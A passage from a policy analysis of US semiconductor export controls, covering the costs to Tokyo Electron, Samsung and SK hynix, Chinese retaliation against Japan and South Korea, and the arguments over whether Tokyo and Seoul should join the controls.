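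Money was also a problem. China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) quotes the local county executive, Anthony Picente, as saying that Solidigm still needed licences and that a federal tax credit would expire at the end of the year. In October SK hynix had shelved plans to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, citing market volatility, after South Korean authorities raised concerns about its shareholders. Solidigm says it is considering sites around the world and has not decided.

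The $45 billion is a poor measure of what the controls cost SK hynix, because the company has not spent it. SK hynix lost the profit from extra Dalian output, which might have reached the market during the glut that TrendForce forecasts. But the episode shows how reluctant Washington is to make exceptions. If the prospect of two large factories in New York was not enough to get a licence for Dalian, a new Korean export law might not be enough either.

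### Chinese machines as insurance

Both Korean firms have spent about two years testing etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai toolmaker, for use in their Chinese plants in case American support for those plants ends. This is according to Bangkokbiznews (2026), a Thai business news site that retold a Reuters report in August. The firms fear that Washington may restrict repairs and spare parts as well as new machines. Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights says that Chinese tools cost 20–30% less than comparable foreign ones. Neither company yet uses AMEC's machines widely in production.

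A month earlier, Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, had described the opposite policy, with both companies reportedly replacing some Chinese-made tools with South Korean, American and other machines. Both reports could be true if the firms want Chinese tools only for their plants in China and are removing them elsewhere, though neither company has confirmed this. Controls that made it hard to service those plants would give the firms more reason to buy from AMEC, and approval from Samsung or SK hynix would help it win other customers. That would work against the purpose of the controls, which is a good reason for allied governments to exempt Korean-owned plants.

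### Tokyo Electron and its Japanese peers

Tokyo Electron's annual sales rose from 1.40 trillion yen in the year to March 2021 to 2.43 trillion in the year to March 2025, according to its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025). Much of that revenue came from China, but China's share has since fallen. The figures below come from the company's results, as reported in AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, other AllMind summaries, and *Export Control Guide for Semiconductor Equipment Makers* by Hamamoto (2026), who works for a seller of export-control software.

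| Period | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 42.7% |
| January–March 2025 | 34.3% |
| April–June 2025 | 38.6% |
| January–March 2026 | 26.8% |
| Full year to March 2026 | 34.1% |

Japan's five largest chip toolmakers (Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai Electric) saw their combined equipment sales to China fall to 1.47 trillion yen in the year to March 2026. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei, reports that this was the first such fall. It mostly gives the drop as 10%, but once as 12%.

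TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025) attributes Tokyo Electron's shrinking Chinese orders to American export controls. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because Japan's own controls began in July 2023 but the five companies' combined sales to China did not fall until the year that began in April 2025. Tokyo Electron told investors that the drop in early 2025 came from shipments made ahead of schedule and from a peak in spending by newer Chinese customers. Quartr's *Kokusai Electric (6525) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026) similarly describes Kokusai Electric's Chinese sales of DRAM equipment as returning to normal.

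Nikkei instead points to Chinese substitutes. Chinese chipmakers must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and the target for older types of chip is due to rise to about 70% by 2027. The Japanese losses were concentrated in front-end tools, which form the circuits on a wafer. Combined sales in China fell by nearly 20% at the three companies that make these tools, but grew at Advantest, which specialises in testing chips, and Disco, which specialises in cutting and grinding them. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC have advanced most in front-end tools, but these are also the main target of export controls, so either substitution or the controls could explain the pattern.

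Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year (4Q) Earnings Preview* puts Chinese spending on tools at $49.3 billion in 2025, only 0.5% less than the year before. If the market barely shrank while Japanese sales fell by a tenth, other suppliers must have gained. The two figures do not cover exactly the same period, and some of the gain may have gone to American or European firms, but substitution of Chinese tools for Japanese ones looks like the larger cause of the fall. The controls probably contributed indirectly by giving Beijing a stronger reason to insist on domestic machines.

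Joining would cost Japan less than the full value of the sales its firms would give up, because some of those sales are likely to disappear anyway as Chinese toolmakers improve.

### How much Tokyo Electron could lose

A simple calculation gives an idea of the scale:

lost sales = annual sales × China's share × share of Chinese sales newly barred

Tokyo Electron sold 2,443.5 billion yen of equipment and services in the year to March 2026, and 34.1% of that, about 833 billion yen, came from China. The company does not publish how much of its Chinese revenue comes from buyers on American lists, so any figure for that share is an assumption. The House Select Committee's sales data for 2024 offer a rough guide. Buyers already on an American list accounted for about 20% of the company's Chinese revenue, and the wider group that Washington had listed by February 2025 accounted for about 50%.

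- **Low case, 20% newly barred:** 167 billion yen a year ($1.1 billion), or 6.8% of total sales.
- **High case, 50% newly barred:** 417 billion yen a year ($2.6 billion), or 17% of total sales.

Both estimates could be too high. Tokyo might license some of these sales, as Washington does, and the losses would be about a fifth smaller if calculated with the early 2026 share of 26.8%. A strict China-wide ban on key tools, as in the MATCH Act, could push losses above the high case because it would also cover buyers that are not on any list. A servicing ban would also cost Tokyo Electron income from machines it has already sold.

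Lam Research already works under American rules, which it says have reduced its Chinese revenue and may reduce it further. China still supplied 35% of its sales, or $2.89 billion, in the quarter to 27 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026). That is slightly more than China's share of sales at Tokyo Electron in its last full year. The companies sell different machines, but Lam's figures suggest that a toolmaker can keep a large Chinese business under current US controls.

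Tokyo Electron could absorb either loss now. Its finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, expects tools for advanced chips to offset the decline in China. The company forecast sales of 1.57 trillion yen for April to September 2026, about 390 billion more than a year earlier. That six-month increase would nearly match the high case's annual loss. Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) reports that the company now expects operating profit to rise by 87% this year, to 1.17 trillion yen. But AI spending may slow, and Chinese customers who have switched to Naura or AMEC may not come back.

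### What slower Chinese rivals would be worth

Samsung and SK hynix have something to gain if Japan tightens its limits on chipmaking tools and servicing, because that would slow their Chinese rivals CXMT and YMTC. The two Korean firms make about three-quarters of the world's DRAM and more than half of its NAND, and the Chinese firms are trying to take part of both markets. Competition from YMTC is already adding to the pressure on the Korean firms' NAND business.

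Company accounts do not show what that delay is worth, but the sums involved are large. Memory makes up about two-thirds of South Korea's chip exports, which implies memory exports of roughly $116 billion in 2025. As an illustration, if slower Chinese expansion kept memory prices 1% higher than otherwise, Korean exporters would earn about $1.2 billion more a year. That is slightly more than Tokyo Electron's low-case loss, and nearly all of it would be profit, whereas a toolmaker that loses a sale also avoids the cost of building the machine. AMRO notes that memory prices have fallen by 40–60% in past downturns, so the ordinary cycle could easily hide an effect of this size.

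Japan has less to offset its losses than South Korea does. Its storage-memory maker Kioxia would benefit if YMTC grew more slowly, but its toolmaker Tokyo Electron would not. The Japanese government would therefore be asking its toolmakers to give up revenue for a policy that commercially benefits South Korean companies most.

Whether the Korean companies gain or lose depends on how the rules treat their plants in China. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, an article on the South Korean news site Newsway, expects the MATCH Act to make it harder for Samsung and SK hynix to expand and upgrade those plants, but to help them in the long run by holding back CXMT and YMTC. 고 considers the bill's exemption for foreign-owned plants decisive. Both companies would probably gain if the exemption covers repairs and spare parts. Otherwise, Japanese and American engineers could need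 permission to fix machines in plants that make more than a third of SK hynix's memory.

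## Chinese retaliation and the arguments in Seoul and Tokyo

Chinese retaliation could cost Japan and South Korea more than the sales their companies would give up by joining the US controls. Chinese officials threatened Japan over chipmaking tools in 2024, and Beijing restricted trade with Japan in several ways in 2026, though it gave other reasons for those restrictions. It has done much less to South Korea. Ministers in Tokyo and Seoul have said little in public about the American request, so most of the open debate comes from analysts.

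### China's warnings and measures

| Date | Warning or measure | China's stated reason | Link to chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Suspended rare earth exports to Japan for a time | None officially; it followed a clash in disputed waters | None |
| Spring 2023 | Barred operators of critical infrastructure from using Micron's memory | Micron had failed a cybersecurity review | Probable retaliation for American controls, against an American company |
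| 2023 | Warned Japan about its licence rule for 23 types of tool | Objection to the rule | Direct |
| July 2023 | Announced export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips | National security | Came in the month Japan's tool controls took effect, but covered all countries |
| By September 2024 | Privately threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation | Possible new Japanese limits on tool sales and servicing | Direct |
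| 24 February 2026 | Banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put 20 more on a watch list | Japan's remilitarisation and nuclear ambitions | None stated |
| 29 June 2026 | Added 20 entities to each list | The same; for the watch list, unverifiable users and uses | None stated |
| 7 September 2026 | Required deposits of up to 99.2% on Japanese dichlorosilane | Dumping that harmed Chinese producers | None stated, though chipmakers use the chemical |
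| 16 October 2026 | Proposed licences for exports of memory design technology | Routine update, aimed at no country | Indirect; could affect Samsung and SK hynix |

The 2024 threat concerned tools and servicing, the two areas where Washington wants the most from Japan. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly made the threat in meetings with their Japanese counterparts. The reported threat named no particular measure, and it was Toyota that told officials in Tokyo that Beijing might cut off critical minerals carmakers need. The report relies entirely on unnamed sources, and China's foreign ministry said only that it opposed luring other countries into a technology blockade. But American and Japanese officials took the risk seriously enough to work on securing mineral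 supplies, and they had the 2010 suspension as a precedent.

The two lists of 2026 differ in severity. China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026) describes the control list as an absolute ban on exports of dual-use goods, while companies on the watch list face closer scrutiny. The bans can cover rare earths, as a reporter pointed out to Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, on 30 June (transcript, Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, METI, 2026). *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*, by Liu, Ding and Xing (2026) in the state-run Global Times, names Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' shipbuilding arm and the National Institute for Defense Studies among the entities on the control list. Subaru, which makes aircraft parts as well as cars, is on the watch list.

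Dichlorosilane is a gas that chipmakers use to form thin films of silicon and other materials on wafers. Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). At the top deposit rate, a Chinese company importing $1 million worth must deposit $992,000 with customs while the investigation continues. The measure hurts Japanese exporters such as Shin-Etsu Chemical but also raises costs for Chinese chipmakers that still need the Japanese product.

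### Would China retaliate over chip controls?

The 2026 measures clearly show that China can hurt Japanese companies. They are much weaker evidence of how China would respond if Tokyo restricted more tools, because China tied the entity lists to Japan's military policy and the deposits on chemicals to dumping.

Those official reasons may not be the real ones. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested in November 2025 that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan, and the newspapers Asahi and Yomiuri treated the June lists as a response to that remark. Jiji Press's *Japan Urges China to Withdraw Antidumping Measures* (2026) places the chemical deposits in the same campaign. If the newspapers are right, Beijing was retaliating over Taiwan, which it regards as its own territory, and it might not go as far over chipmaking tools.

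Japan's 2023 tool controls offer a closer test. The news site Verdict reported that China warned Tokyo about them. Soon afterwards China began requiring licenses for gallium and germanium exports, but it does not appear to have imposed a ban aimed at Japan alone. That is mildly reassuring, although the controls were fairly light and Japanese toolmakers' sales to China kept rising. A ban on servicing would do more damage to Chinese factories and might provoke a stronger response.

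The 2024 threat may also have worked. American officials told Leonard and colleagues that they expected a deal with Tokyo by the end of that year, and their aims included limits on repairs. In early 2025 Japan still had no general limits on servicing. If fear of retaliation held Tokyo back, the fact that China did not retaliate is weak evidence of how it would respond if Tokyo went ahead.

China's ban on Micron suggests which companies would be most at risk. *South Korea* (Triolo 2023), a study by a technology policy consultant, describes the ban as retaliation for American controls and for the listing of YMTC. Chinese customers could replace Micron's memory with Korean products, so the ban did China little harm. Tokyo Electron's best machines would be harder to replace, so Beijing would more likely target Japanese goods that Chinese firms can already make, or minerals that Japan must buy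 from China. The losses could then fall on carmakers and chemical companies that sell no chipmaking tools.

Refusing the American request would not protect Japan from this pressure, since the quarrel over Taiwan would continue. But China could escalate much further, by moving companies from the watch list to the control list or by restricting minerals for civilian industry.

### South Korea's exposure

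No comparable private threat to Seoul over chip controls has become public. The nearest equivalent is a November 2026 Global Times commentary, which appealed to Korean interests without making a threat. It urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure and said that Washington was "leaving South Korea to bear much of the commercial and strategic cost".

South Korea also has reason to fear Chinese retaliation. In 2017, after Seoul agreed to host an American missile defence system, Chinese authorities closed dozens of stores run by the Korean company Lotte, citing fire safety, and Chinese travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea. As with Japan in 2026, the official reason was unrelated to the dispute.

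American law has blocked Korean sales of advanced HBM to China since December 2024, and Beijing does not appear to have punished South Korea for it. One explanation is that China blames Washington because the rule is American. If so, a Korean law would give China reason to blame Seoul. Another explanation is that China needs Korean memory, and penalties on Samsung or SK hynix would raise costs for Chinese makers of phones and servers. That would still be true if South Korea passed its own law.

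China's draft export rule of October 2026 would give Beijing a new way to apply pressure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists design technology for three-dimensional flash memory among the items that would need an export licence. In *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*, Downing (2026) writes that the rule also covers DRAM technology, but not finished chips or storage drives.

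The concern for the Korean firms is wafer bonding, which YMTC uses to join a wafer of memory cells to another holding their control circuits. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly discussed patent licences with YMTC, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026) links the technique to Samsung's next generation of storage memory, which has more than 400 layers. Under the draft, provincial officials would have 30 working days to judge an application and, once the parties had signed a contract, another 15 to issue the licence. A refusal might force Samsung to design around YMTC's patents or risk a lawsuit.

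The rule is still a draft, and it exempts technology already in the public domain. That exemption might cover published patents but might not extend to a licence to use them. YMTC would also lose royalties if Beijing blocked a deal. China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine, and the 40 additions include solar panels and biomedicine, so the Korean firms are unlikely to be the main target, though the rule could still hurt them.

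### What ministers have said

Japan's government has justified its existing controls by the risk of military use. In March 2023 Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the industry minister, said that converting advanced chips to military applications "could prevent the maintenance of international peace and security", according to METI. He also cited the need to complement the Wassenaar Arrangement and other countries' recent controls. He knew of the commercial risk, as a reporter had reminded him a month earlier that China was the largest foreign market for Japanese tools, with 33% of sales in fiscal 2021 (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023).

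Tokyo wrote the 2023 rule to cover exports to every country. An unnamed Japanese official told Reuters of "an odd discomfort" with American rules that single out China, because "all you need to do is control the item". Tokyo could still refuse licences for China under this rule, but an equivalent of the Entity List would be harder to reconcile with the principle of controlling items rather than countries.

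Japanese ministers have been much more outspoken about Chinese restrictions. On 24 February 2026 Kei Sato, the deputy chief cabinet secretary, called the first export bans "absolutely intolerable and extremely regrettable", according to Lokmat Times' *Japan lodges strong protest against China's export ban, demands immediate withdrawal*. His superior, Minoru Kihara, demanded on 8 September that China withdraw the chemical deposits. The same day Akazawa objected that dual-use controls "targeting only Japan run counter to international trade practices", according to Adnkronos' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* (2026). Beijing could make the same objection if Japan adopted controls aimed only at China.

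Japanese ministers have said little in public about servicing or the MATCH Act. An American official claimed in 2024 that Japan had built a consensus across its government for further curbs, but Japan has not visibly acted on it.

South Korean leaders have spoken mainly about their companies' plants in China. Triolo recounts that President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the conditions attached to American chip subsidies in March 2023, and that his industry minister, Lee Chang-yang, asked Gina Raimondo the next month to resolve the uncertainty. Seoul reportedly wanted subsidised companies to be free to expand their Chinese plants by 10%. The final American rule allowed 10% for older types of chip but only 5% for advanced ones. South Korean officials were also somewhat dismayed when Washington urged Samsung and SK hynix not to take over the Chinese orders that Micron had lost.

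The public response to the HBM rule was modest. On 6 December 2024 the trade ministry announced that one of its division directors had met Korean toolmakers, who asked for more government help, according to *'US Export Control Emergency' Semiconductor Equipment Industry, "Government Please Take Active Role"* (The Asia Business Daily). South Korean ministers have said little publicly about whether Seoul would restrict HBM under its own law or join multilateral controls on tools.

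The Dutch government has openly fought the MATCH Act. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that it was trying to stop the bill, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, according to Chen Qingrui (2026), in *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense*. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, shared the aim of keeping advanced technology from misuse but said at the meeting that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

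The Dutch government can speak more openly because it has the European Union's trade powers behind it, while Japan and South Korea each negotiate alone and depend heavily on American forces for their defence. Their silence could mean that they accept the American request or that they are resisting it in private.

### Security, supply and a say in the rules

*South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production*, a paper from the Washington think tank ITIF, makes a commercial case for moving closer to the United States. China bought $46.6 billion of South Korean chips in 2024, or 32.8% of South Korea's chip exports, while the United States bought 7.5%. (AMRO's long-run share of about 60% for China also counts Hong Kong.) ITIF expects China's share to shrink whatever Seoul does, because Beijing has put more than $150 billion into its own chip industry. It therefore argues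 that South Korea should protect its place in the American supply chain and ask for tariff relief in return.

ITIF recommends that South Korea keep exporting chips to China but ban transfers of technology with military potential, which falls short of full alignment with US controls. It concedes that closer alignment would expose Korean firms to Chinese retaliation. South Korea got 47.5% of its rare earth inputs from China in 2024, and Chinese export licences require sellers to disclose their customers, so Beijing can see which factories depend on its materials. Seoul plans to reduce its reliance on China for key industrial materials from 70% to 50% by 2030, but the MATCH Act could force a decision in 2027.

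Washington is threatening Samsung and SK hynix with higher tariffs unless they build more in the United States, and American trade officials have proposed extra duties of up to 25% on Korean products (Lee Min-hyung, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). Seoul could offer to join the export controls in exchange for tariff relief, but nothing suggests that Washington would accept.

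The alliance matters more to Japan than tariffs, because Japan would need American help in a war over Taiwan. Supporters of joining the controls can argue that an ally which wants protection should not equip China's chip industry. The events of 2026 weaken the assumption that Washington would support Japan in return. Tokyo expected firmer support when China retaliated over Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, but analysts quoted in The Star's *China's pressure campaign tests Trump's commitment to Japan* (2026) say that Washington held back. If they are right, Tokyo cannot count on American help against Chinese retaliation for restricting chipmaking tools.

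Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that the United States cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. Park is probably right about tools, given how much Japanese equipment Chinese memory makers use. Washington's need for allies also gives Tokyo and Seoul bargaining power. Park concludes that Washington should acknowledge and offset the uneven costs to its allies. The MATCH Act instead relies mainly on a deadline and penalties.

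Joining might also give the two governments a say in how Washington writes its rules. According to Triolo, American officials had not told industry that the October 2022 controls would cover memory, and then realised that toolmakers would have to withdraw their engineers from Korean-owned plants. The officials spent a weekend arranging a one-year exemption, and industry officials recalled being minutes from pulling people out. Earlier consultation with Seoul might have prevented this. But influence gained by cooperating may not last, since the MATCH Act could end Japan's current exemption.

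### Sovereignty, burdens and Washington's changes of course

James Jungbok Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that American policy works against itself. Washington wants Korean companies to invest in the United States, but, as in the Dalian dispute, it restricts their plants in China, whose profits could help pay for that investment. He warns that Beijing is exploiting the resulting resentment. His criticism is fair, but most of these burdens come from American rules that already bind Samsung and SK hynix, and staying out would not lift them. The criticism is a better reason for Seoul to demand secure terms for the plants before agreeing to anything than it is for staying out.

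The sovereignty argument has a similar limit. In *High technology and economic statecraft* (2024), Seungjoo Lee of Chung-Ang University in Seoul identifies technological sovereignty and more diverse supply chains as central aims of South Korean policy. Copying another country's export rules under threat fits poorly with technological sovereignty. But if the MATCH Act passes, the alternative is direct American control. A Japanese law would at least leave licensing decisions with Japanese officials, though Beijing would hold Tokyo responsible for them.

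The allies' best reason to hesitate is Washington's own record. China tightened its rare earth controls in April and October 2025. The United States then allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and China suspended its stricter controls until November 2026, according to *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry*, from the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo research institute. CISTEC, Japan's export control centre, observed in *米中協議の概要（2025年11月~2026年3月､パリ協議）* (2026) that both powers were keeping their controls as leverage while avoiding changes that would seriously harm the other's economy.

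Japan could therefore give up tool sales and provoke Beijing, and Washington could then relax its own limits in the next round of talks. Beijing has also seen that pressure over rare earths can bring concessions from the United States, and Japan is more vulnerable to such pressure. Supporters of the controls can fairly reply that Washington has been steadier on tools than on AI chips, as SK hynix found in Dalian. But every H200 sold to China reduces the value of keeping Japanese tools out of Chinese memory plants. Tokyo and Seoul could reduce the risk by writing controls that expire, or loosen automatically, if Washington weakens its own.
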